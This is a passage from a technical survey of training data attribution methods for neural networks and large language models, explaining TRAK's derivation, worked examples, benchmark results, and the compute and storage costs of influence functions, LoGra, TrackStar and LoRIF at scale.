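Influence functions give almost the same expression. The derivative of $\log(1+e^{-f})$ with respect to $f$ is $-(1-p)$, so the gradient of the loss on $z_i$ is $-(1-p_i)\phi_i$. The second derivative is $p(1-p)$, so $\Phi^{\top}R\,\Phi$ is $n$ times the Gauss-Newton Hessian in the projected space. Putting these into the influence function for the log-odds gives the numerator of Pregibon's formula. With one model, TRAK is therefore an influence function with a projected Gauss-Newton Hessian, except that it replaces $R$ with the identity matrix. *Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution* (2025) describes TRAK in much the same way and adds TRAK's projection,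 averaging and thresholding to a different influence function.

Park and colleagues dropped the two terms because the scores worked at least as well without them. They tested several versions on CIFAR-2, which contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10:

| Version | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.499 |
| With the leverage term | 0.499 |
| With $R$ | 0.403 |
| With both | 0.430 |
| Without the factor $1-p_i$ | 0.391 |
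| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

The inverse matrix matters most. Without it, the score is a gradient dot product weighted by the example's error, much like TracIn with a single checkpoint. The result for $R$ is harder to explain, since $R$ is part of the formula derived from the theory. TRAK's success evidently doesn't come from approximating the leave-one-out effect as closely as possible. Park and colleagues also used CIFAR-2 as their main dataset while designing TRAK, so these choices may suit CIFAR-2 better than other tasks.

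### Three training examples

Suppose we have three training examples with projected gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the query's projected gradient is (1, 0). Then

$$\Phi^{\top}\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1} = \big(\tfrac23,\; -\tfrac13\big)$$

Taking the dot product of this vector with each training gradient and multiplying by $1-p_i$ gives the scores.

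| Example | Projected gradient | $p_i$ | Dot product with query | With the inverse matrix | TRAK score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.067 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.333 | −0.167 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.067 |

B shares nothing with the query, so their dot product is zero, yet B has the largest score in magnitude. This is because C's output depends on the sum of the two parameters. Training on B raises the second parameter, which improves the fit to C, so training on C raises the first parameter less. The query depends only on the first parameter, so including B makes the model slightly worse on the query. B's effect is large because the model gives B's correct class a probability of only 0.5, so training on B still pushes the second parameter up strongly.

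A and C have the same dot product, and their TRAK scores happen to be equal too. The inverse matrix gives A twice as much weight as C, because C's effect is divided between two parameters. But the model fits A better, so the factor $1-p_i$ is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for C, and the two differences cancel.

Pregibon's full formula gives 1.03 for A, −5.56 for B and 2.22 for C. The signs match TRAK's and B still has the largest effect, but the numbers are 15 to 33 times as large and A no longer ties with C. TRAK's scores are useful for ranking examples, but they are not changes in log-odds.

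### Averaging and thresholding

The next step averages over $M$ models, each trained on a random subset of the data, usually half of it, and each with its own random projection. TRAK averages the two parts of the score separately and then multiplies them:

$$\bigg[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_m(q)^{\top}\big(\Phi_m^{\top}\Phi_m\big)^{-1}\phi_{m,i}\bigg]\;\bigg[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(1-p_{m,i})\bigg]$$

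On CIFAR-2, averaging the finished scores instead lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.416.

As with datamodels, training on random subsets helps with redundant data, because a random half often contains only one of two duplicates. The average over models then approximates the effect of adding an example to a random half of the data. Strictly, the formula applies only to examples a model has trained on, but Park and colleagues use every model to score every example because this gave slightly better results.

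The last step assumes that each query depends on only a few training examples. It moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets a score to zero if it would change sign. If the amount is 0.1, the scores of A, B and C become 0, −0.067 and 0. For CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues chose the amount that best predicted the outputs of the models they had already trained. For ImageNet, they kept 1,000 scores per query, since each class has about 1,300 training images. Thresholding did not help on the two tasks with only two classes.

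### How well the scores predict retraining

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on CIFAR-2, CIFAR-10, the full ImageNet dataset and QNLI, a task where the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. For QNLI they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on 50,000 examples. For each task they drew 100 random halves of the training data, trained five models on each half, and averaged the five outputs. They computed the LDS over 2,000 queries. Times are in minutes on one A100 processor and include the time spent training the models.

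| Task | TRAK: LDS | TRAK: minutes | Datamodels: LDS | Datamodels: minutes | TracIn: LDS | Influence functions: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 | 3 | 0.162 | 500 | 0.056 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 | 20 | 0.199 | 2,500 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| QNLI | 0.416 | 640 | 0.344 | 176,000 | 0.077 | 0.114 |
| ImageNet | 0.188 | 2,920 | 0.145 | 525,000 | 0.008 | 0.037 |

TRAK had a higher LDS than datamodels on every task and took between 125 and 275 times less computation. It used 5 to 100 trained models, while datamodels used 1,000 to 30,000. The table shows that TRAK needs much less computation for a given accuracy, but datamodels can overtake it when they have many more models to learn from.

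The comparison with the other gradient methods is less even. Influence functions used only the last layer, because including more layers made LiSSA diverge or run out of memory. On ImageNet, TracIn used one model and TRAK used 100. When Park and colleagues restricted TRAK to the last layer but kept 100 models, its LDS fell from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI, about the same as influence functions with a similar setup. Much of TRAK's advantage therefore comes from using gradients from the whole network.

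Even the best of these results leave a lot unexplained. Vary and colleagues estimate that seed noise would limit a perfect method to about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 with five models per subset, while TRAK with 100 models reached 0.413. TRAK's scores for individual training images also agree only weakly with those of datamodels. Among the images to which datamodels gave any weight, the rank correlation with datamodel scores was 0.26 for TRAK, 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn.

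Removal tests on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, give more direct evidence about the top of TRAK's ranking. Park and colleagues chose 100 pairs of images and captions. For each pair, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the training set, and retrained ten times. The similarity between the image and its caption, normalised to the spread across the dataset, fell by 0.36. Removing the 400 examples most similar to the pair lowered it by only 0.11, and removing TracIn's top 400 had no significant effect.

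### Tracing facts in a language model

Park and colleagues also tested attribution for facts that a language model had learned. They used FTRACE-TREx, a benchmark that Ekin Akyürek and colleagues had built from about 1.56 million short encyclopedia abstracts, each labelled with the facts it states. Park's team fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, to fill in missing names in these abstracts. For each fact that the model got right only after fine-tuning, they tested whether attribution methods ranked the abstracts stating it above 300 others.

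The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if a correct abstract always comes first and 0.5 if the first correct one always comes second. On this measure, BM25, which only matches words, scored 0.77, TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn scored 0.09.

TRAK looks poor by this measure, but an abstract that states a fact is not necessarily the one that taught it to the model. Park and colleagues therefore chose 50 facts that the fine-tuned models always answered correctly, removed different sets of abstracts, and fine-tuned again, averaging over eight models:

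| Abstracts removed | Number | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34 points |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10 points |
| All those labelled as stating one of the facts | 10,780 | 12 points |

Removing the examples TRAK selected had about three times the effect of removing those BM25 selected, although the two sets were almost the same size. The last row is more surprising, because the model still answered 88% of the questions after every abstract known to state the facts was removed from its training data. Some abstracts that state the facts may not have been labelled, but Park and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result. The model could also combine facts from different texts, or learn from a similar sentence about something else. For example, "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" might help it work out what to call a person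 from Korea.

This is good evidence that TRAK finds texts that matter to the model and that a text search misses. But its account is far from complete, since the model kept about two thirds of the facts even when all the texts TRAK chose were removed from its training data. The test also concerned fine-tuning, with an ensemble of ten models, and provides little evidence about facts learned in pretraining.

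### Which steps cause the errors

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out how much error the first three steps introduce. They compare two extreme cases, a query identical to the training example and one independent of all the training data. In the table, $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of parameters, and $b$ the length of the parameter vector that generated the data. The expressions omit constants and slowly growing factors.

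| | Identical query | Independent query |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of removal | $b^2/n$ | $b/n$ |
| Error from linearising | $b^2/n$ | $b/n$ |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula | $b^2/n^{1.5}$ | $b/n^{1.5}$ |
| Projection multiplies the score by | $k/d$ | $\sqrt{k/d}$ |

The leave-one-out formula introduces an error smaller than the effect by a factor of $\sqrt n$, while linearising introduces one as large as the effect itself. But true effects are about $b$ times larger for identical queries than for independent ones, and linearising preserves that gap. The scores can therefore still separate strongly influential examples from irrelevant ones, even if their sizes and exact order are wrong.

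Projection can eliminate the gap between scores for identical queries and scores for independent ones. If $k$ is a hundredth of $d$, scores for identical queries shrink by a factor of 100 and those for independent queries by only 10. Tong and colleagues simulated a classifier with three classes and 200 parameters, and divided the 5th percentile of scores for identical queries by the 95th percentile for independent queries. A ratio below 1 means the two groups overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true effects and 1.49 after they linearised the model and applied the leave-one-out formula. It fell to 1.11 when they projected the gradients to 100 dimensions, 0.89 with 50 and 0.42 with 20.

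Averaging over models partly makes up for a small projection. If we average the finished scores, ten models with $k$ dimensions each separate the two cases about as well as one model with $10k$ dimensions. TRAK instead averages the parts of the score separately, which preserves the gap between the two cases but adds an error in the size of the scores that more models don't remove.

These proofs apply only when a model has fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most of the networks in Park and colleagues' experiments. For larger models, Tong and colleagues only sketch an extension that adds a penalty on the parameters. They found similar patterns on CIFAR-10, but the theory can't be used to predict how small the projection can be for a language model. Park and colleagues kept only one dimension for every 75,000 parameters of mT5-small and could still use the scores to find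 influential texts.

Hu and colleagues' analysis does cover models with more parameters than examples. They point out that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees accurate dot products, but TRAK also inverts a matrix, which can magnify small errors. Without damping, the projected scores are guaranteed to match the unprojected ones only if $k$ is at least the number of directions in which the loss has any curvature. A large network has roughly as many such directions as training examples. TRAK uses no damping and usually a much smaller $k$, so its scores can differ greatly from those of an unprojected influence function.

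Damping lowers the requirement. The number of dimensions then depends on the effective dimension,

$$\sum_j \frac{g_j}{g_j+\lambda}$$

where $g_j$ is the curvature in direction $j$. With curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and a damping of 1, the two terms are 0.91 and 0.09, so the effective dimension is 1. Directions with little curvature hardly count. On small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples, Hu and colleagues found that a $k$ of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough. They recommend choosing the damping first, by its LDS, because the amount that makes projection most accurate is usually too high to give the best scores.

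Park and colleagues found that as the projection dimension $k$ increased, the LDS on CIFAR-2 first rose and then fell, and that the best $k$ was higher for larger ensembles. They suggest that a small projection regularises the regression and stops it from fitting noise. Some limit on $k$ is necessary because, with as many dimensions as training examples, the regression can usually fit each example separately, and a query copied from the training data would get a nonzero score only from its own copy.

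### Why the ensemble is an obstacle

TRAK depends heavily on using several models. On CIFAR-2, its LDS was about 0.10 with one model, 0.20 with five and 0.52 with 100. Different training runs seem to produce gradients with different information about the data. When Park and colleagues averaged the models' kernels and applied the formula once, the LDS was 0.120, compared with 0.499 when they applied it to each model and averaged the results.

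Training extra models is easy on CIFAR-10, where each takes less than a minute. For a large language model, training ten models, each on half of the data, would take about five times as much computation as training the original. If the original cost as much as Olmo 3, the ten would cost roughly $14 million, not including computing and storing the gradients. Even with GPT-2 small, Vary and colleagues used ensembles of no more than five models.

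Saving several checkpoints from each run is cheaper. Park and colleagues computed TRAK scores from 100 checkpoints on CIFAR-10, while varying how many separate training runs the checkpoints came from:

| Training runs | LDS |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 0.350 |
| 6 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.329 |

Cutting the number of runs by a factor of 20 lowered the LDS only slightly. But the LDS was starting to fall more quickly at five runs, and the TRAK paper doesn't report a result for one run, which is all most language model developers have. All the checkpoints from a single run share the same starting parameters and the same subset of the data, so averaging them can't remove the effects of either. Stopping each run early also saves computation, but it lowers the LDS more. With 100 models and a smaller projection, the LDS was 0.308 after 25 epochs, 0.265 after 10 and 0.100 after one.

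*Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes extra models out of existing ones. One version uses dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the units in some layers, so one trained network yields many slightly different ones. On small image classifiers, five networks with dropout gave a higher LDS than 25 separately trained networks. On a small transformer that generates piano music, one network with dropout did better than ten separately trained ones.

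The other version fine-tunes several low-rank adapters, each on a random half of the data. One music model with three adapters had about the same LDS as five separate models, with 78% less training time and 61% less time to compute the scores. These results suggest that much of an ensemble's benefit comes from averaging out noise in the gradients and does not require complete retraining. However, each training set had only 5,000 examples, and none of the models was a language model.

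Checking whether such shortcuts work on large language models is difficult because the LDS needs hundreds of retrained models. *Traceprop* (2026) introduces an attribution method that needs less compute and reports its running time on models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but the retraining limited its LDS measurements to a small transformer.

An ensemble also estimates effects averaged over its models, so it is less suited to investigating one deployed model. For a single model, TRAK has to rely on that model's gradients, which brings back the noise the ensemble was meant to remove. MAGIC scores much higher in that setting, which shows how much of the effect TRAK can miss.

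## Where computation and storage go in a large language model

Extra models are only part of what attribution costs. Even with a single trained model, there are four jobs to pay for:

- fitting the curvature matrix
- computing a gradient for every training sequence
- storing those gradients, or computing them again later
- answering each new query

Every extra model or checkpoint repeats most of this work.

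### Eight billion parameters and 160 billion tokens

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and a training corpus of 160 billion tokens, or 312.5 million sequences of 512 tokens. A gradient takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model forwards and four to work backwards. Computing one for every sequence therefore takes

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (1.6\times10^{11}) \approx 7.7\times10^{21}$$

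operations, as much as one training pass over the corpus. An H100 processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 5,300 hours. That comes to roughly $11,000 at $2 an hour, the price behind the earlier estimate for Olmo 3. With 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Llama 3's training data, the same pass would cost about $1 million.

Storing the gradients is harder than computing them. At 16 bits per number, each gradient takes up 16 gigabytes, and the whole set would fill 5 exabytes. Grosse and colleagues point out that loading full gradients from disk is also slower than recomputing them. In the experiments in *LoRIF*, gradients loaded from solid-state storage at about 3 gigabytes per second. At that speed, one gradient takes more than five seconds to load, while the H100 could recompute it in 0.06 seconds.

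Compressing the gradients reverses this. If we keep only 65,536 numbers per sequence, each gradient takes up 131 kilobytes and the whole set about 41 terabytes. Loading a compressed gradient is then over a thousand times faster than recomputing it.

Curvature is a smaller problem, since we can fit it once on a sample of the data. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, EK-FAC's matrices took up 89 gigabytes.

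Each new query needs its own gradient, one multiplication by the inverse curvature matrix, and a dot product with every training gradient. With the compressed set, the dot products take about 40 trillion operations, which an H100 can do in a fraction of a second. But reading the set's 41 terabytes from a drive at 3 gigabytes per second takes almost four hours. Spreading the data over many drives shortens the read, and answering many queries during one read reduces the time per query.

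The table applies these figures to four methods. It assumes ten checkpoints for TracIn and, for TRAK, ten models each trained on half the data. A "pass" is $7.7\times10^{21}$ operations.

| | Influence functions | TracIn | TRAK | Replay for each query (MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | none | none | 5 passes | none |
| Curvature | one fit, on a sample | none | one small matrix per model | none |
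| Gradients for the corpus | 1 pass | 10 passes | 10 passes | part of each replay |
| Compressed gradients | 41 TB | 410 TB | 410 TB | none |
| New query, with stored gradients | read 41 TB | read 410 TB | read 410 TB | 3 to 5 passes |
| New query, without them | 1 pass | 10 passes | 10 passes | 3 to 5 passes |

Replay also has to save states of the training run. With Adam, each state of this model holds the parameters and two running averages, which take up 96 gigabytes at 32 bits. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library that includes the first public version of MAGIC. The library offers the original scheme, which saves few states but repeats more training as runs get longer, and a new scheme, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The number of states the new scheme saves grows with the square root of the number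 of steps. At 2.1 million tokens per step, our model trains for about 76,000 steps, so the new scheme would save roughly 276 states, or 26 terabytes.

### Streaming the corpus past many queries

A training sequence's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so we can load the gradients for a batch of queries into memory, compute each training gradient once, take its dot product with every query gradient, and discard it. If 200 queries share the $11,000 pass, each costs about $55.

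Each query gradient takes 16 gigabytes, so holding 200 of them in memory is difficult. Grosse and colleagues fit hundreds in memory by approximating each layer's part of the gradient with a matrix of rank 32, meaning a sum of 32 outer products. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this replaces 67 million numbers with $32 \times (4{,}096 + 16{,}384)$, or about 655,000. The rank of a layer's gradient is at most the number of tokens in the query. Multiplying by the inverse curvature matrix can raise the rank above that limit, but on the 52-billion-parameter model the rank-32 version gave almost the same scores as the full one.

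This method, called query batching, compresses only the queries. The training gradients stay exact, and only the scores need to be saved. Bergson has a streaming mode that works on the same principle, so it can score a very large corpus with little storage. But any query added later requires another pass over the training data.

It is also possible to take exact dot products without ever writing out a gradient. Since a layer's gradient is the sum of the tokens' outer products, $\delta_t a_t^{\top}$, the dot product of two texts' gradients is

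$$\sum_t \sum_s (a_t\cdot a'_s)\,(\delta_t\cdot\delta'_s)$$

where the primes mark the second text. For 512 tokens, the vectors $a_t$ and $\delta_t$ for the example layer contain 10.5 million numbers, compared with 67 million in the gradient. But this sum compares every token in one text with every token in the other. By the cost formulas of Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, it takes less computation than forming the gradients when there are only a few texts and queries. Once we compare more than about 13 of each, forming the gradients takes less. Their library estimates both costs for each layer and chooses the lower one. On average, it ran 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

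### LoGra: compressing before the gradient exists

The alternative to streaming is to compute the training gradients once, compress them, and store them in an index for later queries. TRAK does this for smaller models, but for a model with 8 billion parameters its random matrix would take up about 128 terabytes, even if it compressed each gradient to only 4,096 numbers. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, found that TRAK and Arnoldi iteration ran out of memory on models with more than a billion parameters, even on processors with 80 gigabytes.

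Their own method, LoGra, uses the outer-product form of the gradient. It multiplies a layer's inputs $a_t$ by one small matrix $P_{\text{in}}$ and its output derivatives $\delta_t$ by another, $P_{\text{out}}$, and only then multiplies the two together:

$$\sum_t (P_{\text{out}}\,\delta_t)\,(P_{\text{in}}\,a_t)^{\top}$$

This gives the same result as compressing the rows and columns of the full gradient. In the earlier example, $a = (1, 2)$ and $\delta = (3, -1)$ gave a gradient with entries 3, 6, −1 and −2. Projecting $a$ onto (1, 1) gives 3 and projecting $\delta$ onto (1, −1) gives 4, and their product is 12. Multiplying the four gradient entries by the corresponding weights, 1, 1, −1 and −1, and adding them also gives $3 + 6 + 1 + 2 = 12$. LoGra never has to form the full gradient, and its projection matrices take up about 1 gigabyte instead of 128 terabytes.

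LoGra adds a small side branch to each layer. The branch compresses the layer's input, multiplies it by a small matrix of zeros, and expands the result. The zeros keep the branch from changing the model's output, and the gradient of the small matrix is the layer's compressed gradient. LoGra saves this gradient for every training text, along with a curvature matrix computed from the compressed gradients. To answer a query, it compresses the query's gradient the same way, multiplies it by the inverse of the curvature matrix, and takes the dot product of the result with each saved gradient.

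Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using one A100 processor and a billion tokens of web text:

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, tokens per second | 1,740, then 419 | 4,696 |
| Storage | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| Pairs of text and query scored per second | 12.2 | 79,004 |

The first EK-FAC speed is for fitting the K-FAC matrices, and the second is for fitting the corrected eigenvalues. Scoring 256 queries would take EK-FAC about 11,300 hours. LoGra would take about 59 hours to build the index and then less than two hours to search it.

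The speed-up of almost 6,500 times exaggerates the difference between the methods, because EK-FAC handled four queries at a time and LoGra handled 256. When LoGra also handled four, it was about 130 times as fast as EK-FAC. Query batching would have let EK-FAC use each training gradient for many more queries, at least when the user has all the queries ready at the start.

LoGra's index is also large, at about 1.8 megabytes per 512-token sequence, so the full 160 billion tokens would need about 560 terabytes. Choe and colleagues note that storage, not computation, limited them to a billion tokens. Even so, storage is much cheaper than processing time. They put the price of a terabyte of storage at about $0.03 an hour and an A100 at $4 an hour. At that rate, keeping our 41-terabyte index for a month costs about $900, far less than another pass over the corpus.

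In retraining tests on two image classifiers and GPT-2, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly better than gradient dot products. On the large models, unusual texts with large gradients often had the highest unadjusted scores, so Choe and colleagues divided each score by a measure of the text's influence on itself.

### TrackStar: adjusting the gradients for the optimizer and the task

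In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, and then indexed every passage. Their method, TrackStar, processes each gradient in four steps.

**Optimizer correction.** TrackStar divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of $V$, the optimizer's running average of that parameter's squared gradient. This stops a few parameters with consistently large gradients from dominating the score. LESS makes a similar correction, but only to the training gradient, whereas TrackStar also corrects the query gradient. TRAK corrects for curvature only after projection, which has already mixed the gradients of different parameters together.

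**Projection.** TrackStar uses the gradients of every parameter except the token embeddings. The model's 32 layers form eight groups of four, and each group contributes one matrix for attention and one for the MLP layers. TrackStar compresses each of these 16 matrices to 64 rows and 64 columns, which gives $16 \times 64 \times 64 = 65{,}536$ numbers.

**Task-specific curvature.** It multiplies the result by $R^{-1/2}$, where

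$$R = \mu R_{\text{queries}} + (1-\mu) R_{\text{training}}$$

Each $R$ on the right is a matrix of average products of compressed gradient entries. One is computed from the queries and the other from the training texts. Applying $R^{-1/2}$ to both the query and the training text is equivalent to putting $R^{-1}$ between them. To save computation, $R$ omits interactions between the 16 groups of numbers.

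**Normalisation.** Finally, it scales every vector to length 1, so the score is a cosine similarity:

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V}, \qquad \text{score} = \cos\big(G(q),\, G(z)\big)$$

The curvature step deals with a problem that arises when many queries have the same form, such as "X is located in the following country:". All their gradients contain a large component for the wording, so the highest scores go to passages with similar wording. Suppose a query's gradient is (3, 1), where the first number reflects the wording and the second the fact. A passage with gradient (1, 0) then has a similarity of 0.95, and a passage with gradient (0, 1), which bears on the fact, has only 0.32. If the wording component is 3 in every query but the fact component is 1 in only one query out of nine, their average squares are 9 and 1/9. Dividing by the square roots turns the query into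 (1, 3), and the two similarities swap. (This ignores the correlation between the components.)

Using the queries alone would give too much weight to components that are rare among them, so Chang and colleagues mix in the training data. For C4 they set $\mu$ to 0.99, which reduces the weight of about 1,000 of the 65,536 components.

This makes the results more useful for someone looking for the source of a fact, but a passage's score now depends on which other queries the user included. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of what to suppress is somewhat subjective. Normalisation also discards the size of each passage's effect, as in the normalised version of TracIn, but it improved the results greatly here. Without it, long, irrelevant passages often ranked first.

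The finished index took up 87 terabytes, about twice the 41 in our example, because it covered slightly more passages and, judging by its size, stored each number in 32 bits instead of 16. TrackStar scored all 365 million passages against about 5,400 factual queries, without filtering or sampling. At 65,536 numbers per passage, results had nearly stopped improving on the smaller models but were still improving on the 8-billion-parameter model. A larger index would not have fit in memory.

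### LoRIF: storing two short vectors instead of a table

*LoRIF* (low-rank influence functions) aims to solve two problems with LoGra. Reading the index took about 96% of query time in a test on GPT-2 small. The curvature matrix also grows with the square of the number of values kept for each layer, so keeping more values to make the gradients more accurate quickly takes too much memory.

The method first compresses each layer's gradient to a smaller table, as LoGra does. It then approximates that table by a single outer product, $uv^{\top}$, and stores only $u$ and $v$. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses the same representation to trace the loss of safety training, and stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

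A text's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so keeping one outer product discards a lot. But storing so few numbers per text makes it possible to start from a much larger table. LoGra might compress the example layer to a table of 32 by 128, or 4,096 numbers. LoRIF could compress it less, to 256 by 1,024, or 262,144 numbers, and then store only the two vectors of one outer product, which contain 1,280 numbers. In the experiments, this used storage better than keeping a small table intact or using more outer products.

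Dot products are also quick in this form, because the dot product of $u_q v_q^{\top}$ and $u_z v_z^{\top}$ is just $(u_q\cdot u_z)(v_q\cdot v_z)$.

For the curvature, LoRIF finds the $r$ directions in which the training gradients are largest and stores only those. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the sum of the squared training gradients in direction $i$, the score is

$$\frac1\lambda\, g_q\cdot g_z \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lambda(\lambda+\sigma_i^2)}\,(g_q)_i\,(g_z)_i$$

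The two terms combine to give the usual multiplier, $1/(\sigma_i^2+\lambda)$, in the stored directions and $1/\lambda$ in all the others, as if those had no curvature. Arnoldi iteration also keeps only the sharpest directions, but it ignores the rest of the gradient, which LoRIF still includes in the dot product.

On GPT-2 small, with 233,000 training texts, LoRIF had an LDS of 0.34 and answered a batch of queries in under five minutes. LoGra's best LDS was 0.31, with a slightly larger index. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.39 but took 20 hours. Compressing the training gradients therefore reduces accuracy by a much smaller proportion than it reduces time.

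The larger tests used the instruction-tuning data of two openly documented models, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 70B. Since an LDS was unaffordable for models this large, *LoRIF* reports what happens after one more training step on the top-scoring texts, measured as the rise in the probability of the query's text:

| Model and data | Method | Index (GiB) | Time for 1,000 queries | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
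| Olmo 3 7B, 2.2 million texts | LoGra | 1,639 | 782 s | 0.55% |
| | LoRIF, small | 81 | 36 s | 0.50% |
| | LoRIF, large | 647 | 470 s | 0.99% |
| Apertus 70B, 3.8 million texts | LoGra | 1,815 | 1,088 s | 0.18% |
| | LoRIF, small | 334 | 223 s | 0.26% |
| | LoRIF, large | 1,335 | 844 s | 0.39% |

(A GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes.) On Olmo 3, the small LoRIF index did almost as well as LoGra with a twentieth of the storage. The two models' results aren't comparable, because the extra step used 8 texts for Olmo 3 and 48 for Apertus.

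LoRIF does not reduce the computation needed for the gradients. Preparing the Olmo 3 data took about 68 hours on one H200 processor with LoGra and 68 to 72 hours with LoRIF. For Apertus, it took 180 hours on two processors with LoGra and up to 200 hours with LoRIF, even though every text was cut off at 512 tokens.

### Searching less of the corpus

The simplest way to compute fewer gradients is to choose candidate texts whose words match the query. In some experiments, Grosse and colleagues used TF-IDF, a word-matching formula closely related to BM25, to pick 10,000 sequences for each query and scored only those. In our example, this would cut the computation by a factor of about 31,000.

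But the filter excludes any influential text that shares few words with the query, and such texts may be the most interesting ones for studying how a model generalises. It also makes comparisons between queries unreliable. If two queries have different influential texts, the model may have learned the two answers from different sources, or the filter may have let through different candidates.

A random sample avoids this bias but misses most of the corpus. Grosse and colleagues estimated from the distribution of scores that, for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain as many highly influential ones as the filter finds. They scanned at least 10 million. In our corpus, a sample of that size would cover 3.2% of the sequences and have a 72% chance of missing all ten of the most influential. Such a sample can show what kinds of text are influential, but it can't be relied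 on to find the most influential sequences.

### Using fewer parameters

Using gradients from only some layers saves computation and storage but misses any influence through the other layers. Tests of TracIn showed that relying on the last layer alone can be misleading.

For fine-tuning, a developer can avoid the problem by training only low-rank adapters, because their gradients then cover every parameter that changes. This can make replay practical even for a fairly large model. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model with 130 million tokens, most of them from a dataset of hazardous biology, and used MAGIC to score individual tokens by their effect on a biosecurity test. Removing the top-scoring 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The scores found fine-tuning tokens that mattered as a group,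 but adapters can't account for what the model learned in pretraining.

### Smaller models as stand-ins

Computing gradients on a smaller model takes proportionally less computation. Grosse and colleagues used smaller models partly out of necessity, because many of their queries were answers from an AI assistant whose underlying model was larger than any of the four they analysed. The influential texts changed a lot with model size, so the researchers were unsure how far their findings applied to the assistant.

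In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) compared Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, with two stand-ins, smaller versions with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. They also tried a different kind of stand-in, an encoder, which turns each text into a short vector. To train it, they computed Qwen3-4B's adapter gradients for a sample of texts and queries, then adjusted the encoder until the cosine similarities between its vectors matched those between the gradients. They gave extra weight to each query's highest-scoring texts.

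An encoder trained on only 300 examples matched the target's ranking better than any of the stand-ins. Its smallest version, with 68 million parameters, was 18 times as fast as LoGra on the 1.7-billion-parameter stand-in and 35 times as fast as LoGra on the target. With training time included, the encoder was faster overall than LoGra on the stand-in after about 25,000 texts.

These comparisons favour the encoder because it was trained on the same kind of score that the test used. The ranking also averaged each text's influence over all the queries, so it shows little about whether the encoder can find the right texts for a particular query.

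Kachler and colleagues ran a more practical test, in which the methods had to find 66 toxic conversations hidden among about 10,000 harmless ones. They ran two versions, with a 1-billion-parameter model as the target, and measured average precision, which is 1 if every toxic conversation ranks above all the harmless ones. The encoder scored 0.65 and 0.71, and LESS scored 0.66 and 0.76. The encoder took between six and eight minutes, including training, while LESS took about 80. Without the imitation training, the same encoder scored about 0.55 on both versions, so the training did improve its ranking.

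For our corpus, the encoder's vectors would need only 320 gigabytes. But the encoder is much less accurate on kinds of text it wasn't trained on, which is a serious problem for a varied pretraining corpus. It also approximates gradient similarity without any curvature correction, so even a perfect approximation would have that measure's errors.

### The largest models and corpora

As of late 2026, these appear to be the largest published applications:

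| Source | Parameters | Texts scored |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | at least 10 million sequences, sampled from pretraining data |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | 365 million passages, the whole pretraining corpus |
| *LoRIF* | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning texts |
| Liu and colleagues | 110 billion | 512 sequences |

The last row is a speed test on four H200 processors, not a search for influential data, so the largest real search by model size is the one on Apertus, and the largest by corpus is on C4. Nobody seems to have run a search with both a model and a corpus that large. A gradient pass for a 70-billion-parameter model over 15 trillion tokens would take about 820 times as much computation as our example and cost roughly $9 million. An index with 65,536 numbers per sequence would fill 3.8 petabytes. A leading AI company could afford that, but most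 outside researchers could not.

### Access to data, weights and checkpoints

Every method here needs gradients, so someone who can only send prompts to a model can't use any of them. Influence functions, LoGra and LoRIF need the final weights and the training data. TrackStar also needs the optimizer's average squared gradients, which developers often don't release with the weights.

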